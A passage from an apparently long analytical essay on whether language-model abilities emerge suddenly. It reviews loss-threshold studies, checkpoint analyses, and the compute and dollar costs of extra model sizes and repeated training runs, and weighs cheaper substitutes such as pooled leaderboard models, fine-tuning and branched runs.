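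In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) followed much larger models through training. They trained models with 1.5 billion and 6 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens, and one with 32 billion on 2.5 trillion. They saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens, or roughly 60 to 70 per run, and tested these checkpoints on twelve English and Chinese datasets.

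The team plotted scores against pretraining loss instead of model size or training time. On each test, the checkpoints of all three models fell on roughly the same curve, so a small model did about as well as a large one with the same loss. Scores on eight tests improved from the start. On the other four, they stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then climbed gradually. These four were MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of the GSM8K mathematics test.

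Du and colleagues therefore define an ability as emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. If L is the loss and η the threshold, then

score above chance = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise,

where f(L) grows as the loss falls. To translate this into model size, they use the usual power law for a fixed number of training tokens, L = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α. Here N is the number of parameters, L∞ is the loss that no increase in size can remove, and N₀ and α are constants. The score then leaves chance level at

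N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α).

This describes a bend in the curve, and a slow climb can follow a bend. It is better evidence that gains in capability are unpredictable than that they are sharp. Because α is small, a rise that looks steep when plotted against loss can still be gradual when plotted against model size. If α is 0.08, for example, the model must grow almost fourfold to reduce the removable part of the loss by 10%.

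The bend also appeared without all-or-nothing scoring. On MMLU and C-Eval, the probability of the correct option began to rise only once the loss fell below about 2.2. The Brier score improved earlier, but Du and colleagues explain that it can improve while a model is still guessing. On a question with four options, they add up the squared errors for all four, so lower scores are better. A model that always gives option A a probability of 100% scores 1.5 on average, and one that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75, though neither uses the question. Only a score below 0.75 is better than guessing evenly.

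They apply the same argument to the BIG-Bench tasks on which Schaeffer's team had made LaMDA's jumps disappear. If Schaeffer's team divided the score by the number of options, only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing evenly among the options. If so, part of the smooth improvement came from models learning to spread their guesses. This weakens some of the best evidence that the metric causes the jumps.

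An earlier analysis of checkpoints found gradual improvement instead. In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) tested OPT models of six sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench. They looked closely at six tasks on which scores jumped between the finished models. When they added checkpoints from during training, scores on these tasks rose smoothly, which suggests that the jumps came from comparing too few points. But the curves for individual tasks fluctuated a lot, so they could hide small sudden steps.

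The two teams reach different conclusions, but both sets of results fit a curve that is flat for a long time and then bends upwards without a leap. Xia and colleagues found that performance on the six tasks improved greatly once perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, fell below 8. Before that, the models gave increasing probability to correct and incorrect options alike, and the two probabilities began to diverge only late in training. Du and colleagues cite this late divergence as support for emergence.

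Neither study is good evidence about luck, because both compare model sizes without repeating runs. A loss threshold is hard to reconcile with the Qwen runs by Zhao's team, because the training losses in those runs formed a single peak while the MMLU results formed clusters. Berti and colleagues add that loss can stop predicting ability entirely when the test differs from the training data. Loss seems to predict averages over broad tests better than it predicts whether a particular run has learned a particular skill.

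### Sudden changes beneath a smooth loss

Pretraining loss averages over so many different predictions that a sudden improvement in one of them hardly shows. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turned this idea into a mathematical model. They assume that a network learns separate skills, each of which it either has or lacks, and that it learns the most useful ones first. If the kth skill helps on a share of examples proportional to k^(−(α+1)), then after n skills

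loss ≈ a + constant × n^(−α),

where a is the loss that remains when the network has learned every skill. If each skill also takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to model size. The loss then follows a smooth power law even though every skill arrives in one step.

The team demonstrated this with 500 artificial subtasks. In each one, a network had to decide whether the number of ones among three particular bits was odd or even. Some subtasks were much more common than others, with α set to 0.4. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, at different times for different subtasks, while the total loss fell smoothly. With these settings, the hundredth most common subtask makes up about one example in 1,800. Learning it completely lowers the total loss by about 0.05% of its starting value, too little to notice on a plot.

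The steps are easier to see when a task has fewer parts. Baherwani and colleagues trained a one-layer network to predict 16 bits, each dependent on three input bits. The total loss stayed flat for long stretches and dropped suddenly each time the network learned another output bit. The order in which it learned the bits varied with the random seed. When the researchers pushed the attention patterns towards the right input bits, the flat stretches disappeared and the network learned the task almost at once.

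Real text does not divide this neatly. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss on individual tokens across Pythia models of different sizes. On some tokens the loss dropped at one particular size, but on most it fell at several. They suggest that these tokens depend on several skills, but a single skill that improves gradually would produce the same curves.

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, try to separate skills that affect the same example. Their method, POLCA, splits the movement of a network's parameters during training into separate directions and estimates how much movement in each direction changed the loss on each example. The estimate is the slope of the loss in that direction times the distance moved, plus a correction for curvature. They then group examples whose losses changed at similar times. In a network that learned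 to add three-digit numbers, grouping examples by their ordinary loss curves sorted them by digit position, while POLCA also picked out the skill of carrying a digit.

This shows that a total loss curve can conceal when a network learns a specific skill. It is weaker evidence that the learning was sudden. If f(t) is the curve for one example and Δ is a fixed interval, the team places the start of a breakthrough at the t that maximises

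[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)].

This is the point where the curve accelerates most. Even a slow, smooth curve has such a point, so finding one does not prove a breakthrough happened. A test for suddenness would also have to measure how long the change took.

### Why a checkpoint is not a finished smaller run

A checkpoint from the middle of a run is an unfinished model. Developers usually lower the learning rate during training, often along a cosine curve. After a short warm-up, the rate at step t of a run with T steps is approximately

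learning rate = lowest + ½ × (highest − lowest) × (1 + cos(πt/T)).

Halfway through a run, the learning rate is still midway between its highest and lowest values. A Pythia checkpoint at 150 billion tokens has therefore not gone through the final decay, which usually lowers the loss further. A model planned for 150 billion tokens from the start would have finished its decay and might already have an ability that the checkpoint lacks. A rise in capability near the end of a run can come from the falling learning rate as well as from the extra data.

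To deal with this, Du and colleagues trained another 28 models from scratch, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters and 33 billion to 500 billion tokens. Each model's learning-rate schedule ended at its own token count. The models' final scores largely fell on shared curves when plotted against loss, whatever their size and training length. Their intermediate checkpoints followed the same trend with more scatter. So an unfinished model can substitute fairly well for a finished one with the same loss, but not for one trained on the same number of tokens. The comparison covers only abilities that improve from the start, because all 28 models stayed close to chance on the four tests with a threshold.

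## What do extra sizes and repeated runs cost?

Training models of extra sizes is cheap if they are much smaller than the largest model, but repeating the largest model's training run costs as much as the original. Many of the best-known jumps happened between the two largest models in a family, so the extra sizes and repeated runs that could explain them are among the most expensive.

### The price of a finer grid

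The rule of six FLOP per parameter and token comes from counting operations. To predict one token, a model multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total, which takes two FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more per parameter.

If a developer trains every model in a family on the same number of tokens, the cost of a run grows in proportion to model size. If the number of tokens also grows in proportion to size, the cost grows with the square of size, so a model twice as large costs four times as much to train.

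Suppose each model in a grid is r times as large as the one below it, and the grid continues down to very small models. With equal tokens, the second-largest model costs 1/r of the largest run, the third-largest 1/r², and so on. All the smaller models together cost

1/r + 1/r² + 1/r³ + … = 1/(r − 1)

of the largest run. If tokens grow with size, r² takes the place of r and the sum is 1/(r² − 1).

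| Ratio r between sizes | Sizes per tenfold growth | All smaller models, equal tokens | All smaller models, tokens growing with size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 11% of the largest run | 1% of the largest run |
| 4 | 1.7 | 33% | 7% |
| 2 | 3.3 | 100% | 33% |
| √2 (about 1.4) | 6.6 | 241% | 100% |
| 1.1 | 24 | 1,000% | 476% |

When training tokens grow in proportion to model size and each model is twice the size of the one below it, the smaller models together use a third as much compute as the largest. If each model is only √2 times the size of the one below it, the smaller models together use as much compute as repeating the largest run once. The two models just below the largest account for three quarters of that, since they use a half and a quarter of the largest model's compute.

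We can check the formula against Pythia's eight original sizes, which run from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Each model was on average 2.1 times the size of the one below it, and all were trained on the same number of tokens, so the seven smaller models together should have taken about 92% as much computing as the largest. Pythia's developers counted 63,770 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics chip running for an hour) for the seven smaller models and 72,300 for the largest, which makes 88%.

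GPT-3's smaller models used much less compute in comparison, because OpenAI skipped the larger intermediate sizes. All eight models trained on 300 billion tokens, and the seven smaller ones together used 14% as much compute as the largest. A 48-billion-parameter model trained on the same data would have needed 6 × 48 billion × 300 billion = 8.6 × 10²² FLOP, which is 27% of the largest run and nearly twice the total for the seven smaller models. To continue the roughly twofold spacing of the smaller sizes, OpenAI would have needed three more models, of about 25, 48 and 91 billion parameters, which together would have used 94% as much compute as the largest.

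Training one extra model is enough to halve a gap in compute on a logarithmic axis. If the largest model used G times as much compute as the next one down, a model halfway between them on that axis needs 1/√G of the largest run's compute, so the share falls as the gap widens. It is 34% for PaLM, 15% for Gopher and 12% for Chinchilla.

### The price of repeats

Training k runs at every size multiplies the whole bill by k. If tokens grow with size, the total is

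k × r² / (r² − 1) times the cost of one largest run.

Ten runs at each size, with each size double the last, therefore take as much compute as 13 runs at the largest size, and ten of those 13 are the largest-size runs themselves. If a team repeats only the models up to a tenth of the largest size, ten runs at each of those sizes take 13% of the compute of one run at the largest size. If every model trained on the same number of tokens, the same repeats would take as much compute as two runs at the largest size, because smaller models would save less compute.

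Training GPT-3's 13-billion-parameter model a second time would have used 7% of the compute needed to train the largest model. It would have given a first indication of whether the 8.4% score on three-digit addition was typical for that size. Nine more runs, enough to estimate a rough success rate, would have used 67%.

### From FLOP to dollars

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert compute into money for the research organisation Epoch AI:

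cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour.

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that training achieves. For pretraining on Nvidia's H800 chip, which has a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, they assume a utilisation of 15% to 35% and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. The price range is their assumption, not a market quote. For the missing 48-billion-parameter GPT-3 model, a utilisation of 25% and a price of $2 give

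8.64 × 10²² / (9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.25 × 3,600) = 97,000 GPU-hours, or $194,000.

The table applies the same calculation to three other models. Two belong to OLMo 2, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) lists their training compute.

| One training run | Compute | Cost at 25% and $2 | Range of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 at 48B, never trained | 8.6 × 10²² FLOP | $194,000 | $104,000 to $485,000 |
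| OLMo 2 at 7B, 4 trillion tokens | 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP | $360,000 | $190,000 to $900,000 |
| GPT-3 at 175B | 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP | $710,000 | $380,000 to $1.8 million |
| OLMo 2 at 32B, 6 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | $2.7 million | $1.4 million to $6.7 million |

These figures cover one successful pretraining run and exclude salaries, failed attempts and later stages of training. Brown's team judged a second GPT-3 run too expensive in 2020, but on newer chips the compute would cost less than many research grants. The obstacle to filling that gap today is access to OpenAI's data and training recipe, because a model trained on other data would not belong to the same scaling curve.

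Current models cost more to repeat than older ones of the same size because developers train them on far more text. OLMo 2's 7-billion-parameter model used about 13 times as many tokens as Pythia's 6.9-billion-parameter model. Training the Pythia model took 33,500 GPU-hours on Nvidia's A100, an older chip with about a third of the H800's peak speed. At $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour, that would cost $50,000 to $100,000, though the actual cost is probably lower because older chips usually rent for less.

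### What studies with repeated runs used

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* trained each of its small networks on a single A100. The 2,800 addition runs took up to six hours each, or at most 16,800 GPU-hours in total. The 3,000 counting runs took up to two hours each, or at most 6,000 GPU-hours. The largest counting network trained for at most 10,000 steps, each with 128 sequences of 256 tokens, which comes to about 10¹⁷ FLOP. Training the largest GPT-3 model took three million times as much compute.

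Heineman and colleagues spent about as many GPU-hours on just twenty models with 1 billion parameters. Ten differed in their starting parameters and ten in the order of their training data. Each run took about 1,150 GPU-hours, which costs $1,700 to $3,500.

The compute for the 45 PolyPythias runs can be estimated from the original Pythia models, which took 510, 1,030 and 2,540 GPU-hours to train at 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. If the two smaller sizes took no longer than the 70-million one, a set of five runs, one at each size, needed between 4,080 and 5,100 GPU-hours, and nine sets needed 37,000 to 46,000. Together, the 45 runs come to 1.1 × 10²² FLOP, about 3.5% of the compute for the largest GPT-3 run. StabilityAI provided the compute, and Van der Wal and colleagues cite computational constraints as the reason for stopping at 410 million parameters.

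| Repeated runs | Number of runs | Compute of the largest run | Total GPU-hours | Cost at $1.50 to $3.00 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting and addition networks | 5,800 | about 10¹⁷ FLOP (counting) | at most 22,800 (A100) | at most $34,000 to $68,000 |
| 1B models of Heineman and colleagues | 20 | about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 23,000 (H100) | $35,000 to $69,000 |
| PolyPythias | 45 | 7.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 37,000 to 46,000 (A100, estimated) | $55,000 to $138,000 |
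| 7B models of Madaan and colleagues | 10 | 8.8 × 10²¹ FLOP | 71,000 to 165,000 (H800, estimated) | $106,000 to $495,000 |

The compute needed rises quickly above these sizes. Nine more runs of Pythia's 1-billion-parameter model would take about 43,000 GPU-hours, as much as all 45 PolyPythias runs. Nine more at 6.9 billion parameters would take about 300,000 GPU-hours, and nine more at 12 billion about 650,000. Pythia's developers considered training 25 seeds at every size but rejected the idea as ruinously expensive, at about $10 million, which works out to $2.94 per GPU-hour. At that price, 25 seeds at only the three smallest sizes would have cost about $300,000.

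### Frontier models and the share spent on experiments

Estimates for the newest commercial models are much rougher, because developers seldom publish the cost of a run. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. About $500 million of this went to the final training runs of all the models it released, including GPT-4.5. If the estimate is right, none of those runs cost more than about $500 million. The other $4.5 billion went to smaller-scale experiments, synthetic training data, basic research and other development work.

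They then compared OpenAI with two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, that had to disclose their compute spending before going public in January 2026. They estimated the FLOP of each company's released models, converted the totals into dollars and divided by the disclosed spending. The last two columns of this table extend their figures to repeated runs.

| Developer | Research and development compute | Share for final runs | Cost of one repeat of every final run | Nine repeats, as a share of that compute budget |
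|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $500 million | 86% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million | 203% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million | 111% |

Repeating every final run once would have raised OpenAI's spending on research compute by about a tenth. Nine repeats would have nearly doubled it, and would have cost the two smaller companies more than their entire budgets. Training a grid of smaller models below every final model, with sizes a factor of √2 apart and tokens growing with size, would cost the same as one repeat. That is about 11% of what OpenAI already spent on work other than final runs, which may have included some such grids.

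The final runs' shares of spending are uncertain. MiniMax's falls from 22.6% to 12.2% (90% interval 6% to 24%) when its video models are excluded. The final runs account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often. Repeating a whole modern recipe also means repeating reinforcement learning, a later stage that trains the model on graded attempts at tasks. Denain and Wu assume lower chip utilisation for that stage because the model spends much of the time generating text, so each FLOP costs more.

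Budgets have grown since. Epoch AI, drawing on reporting by The Information, estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025, out of total expenses of about $9.7 billion. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. Repeating all of OpenAI's 2024 final runs would cost about 1% of that $50 billion. However, much of the money will pay for running models for customers, and the final runs of 2026 probably cost more than those of 2024.

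### Delay, cluster time and evaluation

A repeat also takes time on a cluster, the group of connected chips that trains a model. Heineman and colleagues used 16 chips per run, so each of their 1-billion-parameter models took about three days. Training Google's largest LaMDA model again would have occupied its much larger cluster for another two months. A developer with one large cluster can train the second copy after the first, which delays the next project, or train both at once on half the cluster each, which takes twice as long per copy.

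Epoch AI finds that the training time of frontier language models has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, and argues that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. Repeating a six-month run could delay a release by six months, which may cost a company more than the chips do. Smaller models cause less delay because a developer can train them as pilots before the main run. Models just below the final size are harder to schedule because each takes a substantial fraction of the final run's time.

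Evaluation can cost more than training when the models are small and the tests are broad. Heineman and colleagues used 94,000 GPU-hours to evaluate 465 models on 30 benchmarks, four times as many as they used to train their twenty 1-billion-parameter models. At $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour, the evaluation would cost about $140,000 to $280,000. Many of the models they tested were larger than the ones they trained, and some came from other developers, so the ratio would be lower for a team that tested only its own runs.

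Testing every checkpoint multiplies the compute needed for evaluation, so van der Wal and colleagues tested accuracy at only 27 of the 154 checkpoints in each run. Testing a single skill takes much less compute. Reading a token takes about two FLOP per parameter, a third of what training on it takes. Testing a 48-billion-parameter model on 2,000 sums, with 500 tokens per prompt, would therefore take about 10¹⁷ FLOP, roughly a millionth of its training compute. Repeating the test at 154 checkpoints would take about 0.02% of training compute.

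### What teams could have afforded

Almost no one can afford dozens of repeats at the largest size. Ten OLMo 2 runs at 32 billion parameters would cost about $27 million, and nine repeats of OpenAI's final runs from 2024 would have cost about $4.5 billion. Heineman and colleagues say that variation between seeds is too expensive to measure at large scales, so they estimate it from the last checkpoints of a single run.

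At smaller sizes, teams have often had enough compute for repeated runs but used it for something else. Pythia's developers trained four models at each of their eight sizes. They trained one set on the full data and another with duplicate documents removed, then trained both sets again after correcting some settings. The four sets took 544,280 GPU-hours, four times the compute for a single set. Because the data or settings differed, none of these runs was an exact repeat of another. The choice made sense for a project about training data and how models learn during training, but the same compute could have trained models from four random seeds at every size.

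Data comparisons also take many runs. Heineman and colleagues analysed 225 small models from an earlier project, which trained models of nine sizes, up to 1.3 billion parameters, on each of 25 training datasets. At 100 tokens per parameter, these models took about 4 × 10²² FLOP in total, less than half the compute of the missing 48-billion-parameter GPT-3 model. The same number of runs on a single dataset would have given 25 seeds at each size.

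Madaan's ten models with 7 billion parameters show that an industrial team can repeat training runs well above PolyPythias' limit. Each model was trained on 210 billion tokens, so all ten together took 8.8 × 10²² FLOP, almost exactly the compute of that missing GPT-3 model. But as van der Wal and colleagues point out, the checkpoints are not public. Other researchers would therefore have to repeat all ten runs to find out whether any skills the original team didn't test split the seeds into two groups.

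## What can stand in for full training runs?

Researchers who cannot pay for more full training runs can study the last checkpoints of one run, pool models that other people trained, fine-tune small models on the task, or derive several models from a single run. These substitutes save most of the training cost, and some fill in missing sizes or checkpoints well. Repeated runs are much harder to replace, because chance effects early in a run carry over into every model made from it.

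### The last checkpoints of one run

A model's test scores keep moving a little until training ends, even when the model has almost stopped improving. Heineman and colleagues use this wobble as a cheap estimate of run-to-run variation. If m₁ to mₙ are the scores of the last n checkpoints and m̄ is their average, then

noise = √(sum of (mᵢ − m̄)² / (n − 1)) / m̄.

Comparing checkpoints from the same run requires more testing but no extra training. At 1 billion parameters, accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a test of school science questions, spanned a range of 1.7 points across the last 30 checkpoints. If the scores follow a bell curve, this range corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.4 points.

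The team used its twenty 1-billion-parameter models to test whether the wobble can replace repeated runs. For each benchmark, they averaged the last checkpoints of each run and measured how much these averages varied between runs. They then compared this spread with the wobble across benchmarks. The R² was 0.82 for the runs that differed in starting parameters and 0.86 for those that differed in data order, where 1 would mean all the benchmarks lie on a straight line. A third R², of 0.95, compares the wobble at the end of a run with the fluctuation over the whole run, so it is not evidence about repeated runs.

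These figures show that benchmarks with more wobble between checkpoints also vary more between runs, but not that the two amounts are equal. R² would be just as high if the spread between runs were ten times the wobble on every benchmark. The ratio could also change from one model to another. For example, neighbouring checkpoints are nearly identical once the learning rate has fallen almost to zero, even if runs with different seeds differ widely.

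A single odd checkpoint can distort the estimate too. Heineman's team drew random subsets from the last 30 checkpoints of OLMo 2's 7-billion-parameter model and compared each subset's standard deviation with that of all 30. On most benchmarks, subsets of 20 checkpoints came within 20% of the full set's standard deviation in over 90% of draws. On MMLU, they did so in only 54% of draws, and subsets of five or ten never did. One outlying score among the 30 would produce this pattern, because a small subset either misses it or gives it too much weight.

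The proxy fails when repeated runs split into two groups, because each run stays in one group. Suppose half of all runs score 85% and half score 5%, as in an earlier example, and each run's score varies by one point between checkpoints. The last checkpoints of a run would then show a spread of one point, while the spread across runs is 40 points. The split would show up only if the run happened to learn the task just before training ended.

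The high R² values make it unlikely that any benchmark split this dramatically among the twenty runs, since a benchmark that did would have fallen far from the line. But models of this size still score at chance on the standard multiple-choice versions of the tests, so the runs couldn't split on those. Checkpoint noise is a reasonable way to judge whether a two-point difference between sizes means anything, but not whether an 80-point jump would happen again.

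### Pooling models by size

Public models come in many more sizes than the models in any one family. Berti and colleagues describe the largest attempt to use them, *Breaking Myths in LLM Scaling and Emergent Abilities* by Sun and Wang (2025). It analyses two snapshots of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which tested openly available models on the same benchmarks. One snapshot has 1,186 models and the other 4,569, with six benchmarks each. Sun and Wang found no sharp transition on any benchmark in either snapshot. Scores changed continuously with model size, although on some benchmarks they fell or fluctuated as models grew.

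*Comprehensive Reassessment of Large-Scale Evaluation Outcomes in LLMs* (Sun, Wang and Søgaard, 2024), an earlier paper on the same 1,186 models, classifies 63% of them as fine-tuned and only 13.5%, or about 160, as pretrained. Their sizes are also bunched together, with a fifth of the models between 6.53 and 6.65 billion parameters and only about 2% above 35 billion. The pool therefore provides far fewer than 1,186 useful points on a scaling curve.

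The larger snapshot has the same weakness. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) counts 1,981 American and Chinese models from that version of the leaderboard, of which 189 are official releases and 1,792 are community fine-tunes or other derivatives. A hundred fine-tuned copies of one model still come from a single pretraining run. This pool will not grow, because the leaderboard had stopped taking submissions by 13 March 2025, when it listed 4,576 models, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026).

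Even a pool of independent models could hide jumps, because of how Sun and colleagues fit the curve. Their model has the form

log(score) = f(log(size)) + shift for the architecture + error.

Each architecture can be better or worse than average by a fixed amount, but all share the same curve f. If families jump at different sizes, the shared curve averages the jumps into a slope.

Suppose the models in each of five families score 25% if they are smaller than some threshold size and 75% if they are larger. The five thresholds are 3, 6, 12, 24 and 48 billion parameters.

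| Model size | Family A | Family B | Family C | Family D | Family E | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 4B | 75% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 35% |
| 8B | 75% | 75% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 45% |
| 16B | 75% | 75% | 75% | 25% | 25% | 55% |
| 32B | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 25% | 65% |
| 64B | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The average rises by exactly ten points with every doubling, although each family improves only in jumps of at least 50 points. Adding a fixed shift for each family does not change the shape of the average. The jumps are still visible in the residuals, the differences between actual and fitted scores. Family A would go from about 17 points below its fitted curve at 2 billion parameters to 23 points above it at 4 billion. Anyone using pooled data to argue against sharp transitions should therefore examine each family's residuals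 separately.

Some evidence suggests that thresholds move between model families. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment from *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), in which models learned facts from invented biographies mixed into web text. The models began to learn these facts abruptly at a certain model size, and also at a certain share of biographies in the mixture. If the critical size depends on the training data, families trained on different data will jump at different sizes.

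The pooled curves are also less gradual than Sun and colleagues conclude. They argue that abilities do not emerge suddenly, because no curve starts with a flat stretch. Yet they also report that MMLU scores did not increase across the smallest fifth of the models, from 0.01 billion to 1.31 billion parameters. That is a flat stretch over a 130-fold increase in size, on one of the tests where Du's team found a loss threshold. The later climb may well be gradual, but a developer who had tested only the small models would have had no warning of it.

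For larger models, Sun and Wang report that adding parameters has unpredictable effects above about 7 billion on the easier benchmarks and 84 billion on the harder ones. The first snapshot has so few very large models that a handful of poor ones could distort the upper end of the curve. These results are good evidence that there is no universal size at which language models acquire an ability, but weak evidence about any one model family.

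### Pooling models by capability

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* avoids part of this problem by replacing model size on the horizontal axis with combinations of benchmark scores. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto collected the scores of 77 pretrained models from 21 families on standard benchmarks. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. One combination, roughly a measure of general ability, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and three together accounted for about 97%.

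They then assume two relationships. Within a family,

capability = starting level + efficiency × log(training compute),

where the starting level and efficiency differ between families. Across all families,

ln(score / (1 − score)) = a + b × capability,

which gives an S-shaped curve for the score on a harder task. With several capability measures, each has its own b. The method requires no training, and the team found that 10 to 20 well-chosen models were enough to reproduce many of the results.

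In the example with five families, plotting scores against general ability instead of size could make the jumps reappear. If family A needs only 3 billion parameters because it learns more efficiently, its general ability at 3 billion should match family E's at 48 billion. All five jumps would then line up and the curve would be steep. So the smooth curves that Ruan's team found for several supposedly emergent tasks are stronger evidence against sudden jumps than smooth curves plotted against size. The team also used models weaker than Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter version to predict the rise in performance, which would be difficult if those models showed no sign of it.

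A jump could still go unnoticed because the capability measure comes from test scores. If a model family improves abruptly on many tests at once between two sizes, the larger model appears both much higher and much further to the right on the plot. Models from other families fill the gap, so the curve looks smooth even though that family jumped across it.

Ruan's team found that within each family, general ability rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, with an R² above 0.9. But families usually have only three to five sizes. With three evenly spaced models, R² stays above 0.9 even if 78% of the improvement happens in one of the two gaps, so these fits don't rule out sizeable jumps between model sizes.

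Neither kind of pooling replaces repeated runs. A base model that scores unusually low for its size or general ability may have had an unlucky seed or different training data, and the pooled results can't show which.

### Dense suites of small models

Suites of models that share a recipe remove the differences between families. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) is one of the densest. It supplied the 225 small models that Heineman's team reused, which were trained on 25 datasets. Their sizes are 4, 20, 60, 90, 150, 300, 530 and 750 million and 1.3 billion parameters. From 60 million up, each size has at most twice the parameters of the one before and uses at most about four times the compute.

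*DataDecide* used three random seeds. If half of runs learn a task, three runs have a 75% chance of including both a success and a failure. If only a fifth learn it, all three runs fail about half the time. The 25 datasets do not count as further repeats, because differences between their results mix the effect of the data with luck.

The suite is especially informative about tasks on which small models score near chance. Heineman and colleagues ranked the 25 datasets by how well models with 150 million parameters performed after training on them, and checked whether the ranking held at 1 billion. On Minerva MATH, a set of difficult mathematics problems, the two sizes agreed on only 51% of the 300 possible pairs of datasets. A coin toss would do as well. The team then switched to a continuous measure,

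bits per byte = −log₂(probability of the correct answer) / length of the answer in bytes,

and agreement rose to 90%. On the school mathematics test GSM8K it rose from 46% to 77%. Small models that almost never solve a problem can still differ consistently in how much probability they give to the solution.

Bits per byte helps less in predicting a jump. Using models with up to 1 billion parameters, the team predicted the scores of a 13-billion-parameter model. On GSM8K, the relative error was 39% for exact match and 6% for bits per byte. But an accurate forecast of bits per byte does not show at what model size exact-match scores will rise above zero. On some tests, bits per byte was also harder to predict than exact match. On SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, the error was 28% for bits per byte and 8% for exact match.

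Heineman's team also used a set of models from *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) that fills gaps in training length as well as size. It combines five sizes, from 190 million to 3.2 billion parameters, with five amounts of training data. Comparing these 25 finished models can show whether a score depends on size, data or total compute, which isn't possible with only one model per size. Like *DataDecide*, the set stops far below 13 billion parameters, the size at which GPT-3's score on three-digit addition began to rise steeply.

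### Moving the rise to smaller models

Fine-tuning can make some sudden rises in capability appear in smaller models. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found that models fine-tuned on a task start to beat chance at a lower level of general capability than models given only a few examples in the prompt. They fine-tuned small models on varying amounts of task data, then fitted a curve to predict where the rise would begin without fine-tuning.

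Suppose, for instance, that models fine-tuned on 10,000 examples rise above chance at 1 billion parameters, those fine-tuned on 1,000 at 2 billion, and those fine-tuned on 100 at 4 billion. Each tenfold cut in data doubles the size required. If the trend continues, models given only ten examples should begin to rise above chance at about 8 billion parameters, a size the team has not trained.

Snell and colleagues tested the method on four benchmarks where larger public models had already risen above chance, including MMLU and GSM8K. In some cases they correctly predicted whether models with up to four times as much training compute would rise above chance. GPT-3's largest model used 14 times as much compute as the second largest, so a forecast with this range would have covered only part of the gap between them.

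Fine-tuning takes very little compute. At 500 tokens per example, 10,000 examples come to 5 million tokens, one sixty-thousandth of the 300 billion used to train each GPT-3 model. A team can therefore repeat it with many seeds, but the spread between those repeats reflects randomness in fine-tuning, not in pretraining. The forecast also estimates where a rise begins but gives little information about how steep it will be. And fine-tuning may move the rise partly by teaching the answer format, which is a separate obstacle on tests such as MMLU.

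Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, group test questions by difficulty and use each group's score curve to predict where the total score will take off. As models grow, scores on hard questions fall and then rise, while scores on easy questions rise, fall and then improve steadily. The two trends cancel out at first, so the total stays flat until the easy questions begin their steady improvement, when it starts to rise sharply. The method requires no new models, but tracing a trend that reverses direction takes several model sizes, so the existing models must be fairly closely spaced in size.

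### Several models from one run

A team can also save compute by sharing most of a training run among several models. It trains one model part of the way, then continues from a saved checkpoint in several branches. In *Does Your Data Spark Joy?*, Blakeney, Paul and colleagues (2024) used short continuations of this kind to compare datasets, as Heineman and colleagues note.

Branching works best when the learning rate stays constant for most of the run and falls only near the end, instead of following a cosine curve. A team can then take any checkpoint from the constant phase, lower the rate over a short stretch of training and get a finished model.

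Suppose a team wants finished models of one size after 50, 100, 150, 200, 250 and 300 billion tokens. Six separate runs would need 1,050 billion tokens. If the learning-rate decay takes up the last tenth of each run, the team can instead train one shared run of 270 billion tokens and branch six decays off it, totalling 105 billion. This largely solves the problem of unfinished checkpoints, because each branch ends in a finished model, and it takes 375 billion tokens, or 36% as many as separate runs.

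Branches are a poor replacement for repeated runs because they share their starting parameters and all the data before the branching point. If the trunk has already learned to copy text, for example, its branches will almost certainly be able to copy as well. Let ρ be the share of the variance between full runs that is already settled when k branches separate. For estimating an average score, the branches are worth only

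k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

independent runs. If ρ is 0.8, ten branches are worth 1.2 runs, and even a thousand would be worth no more than 1.25.

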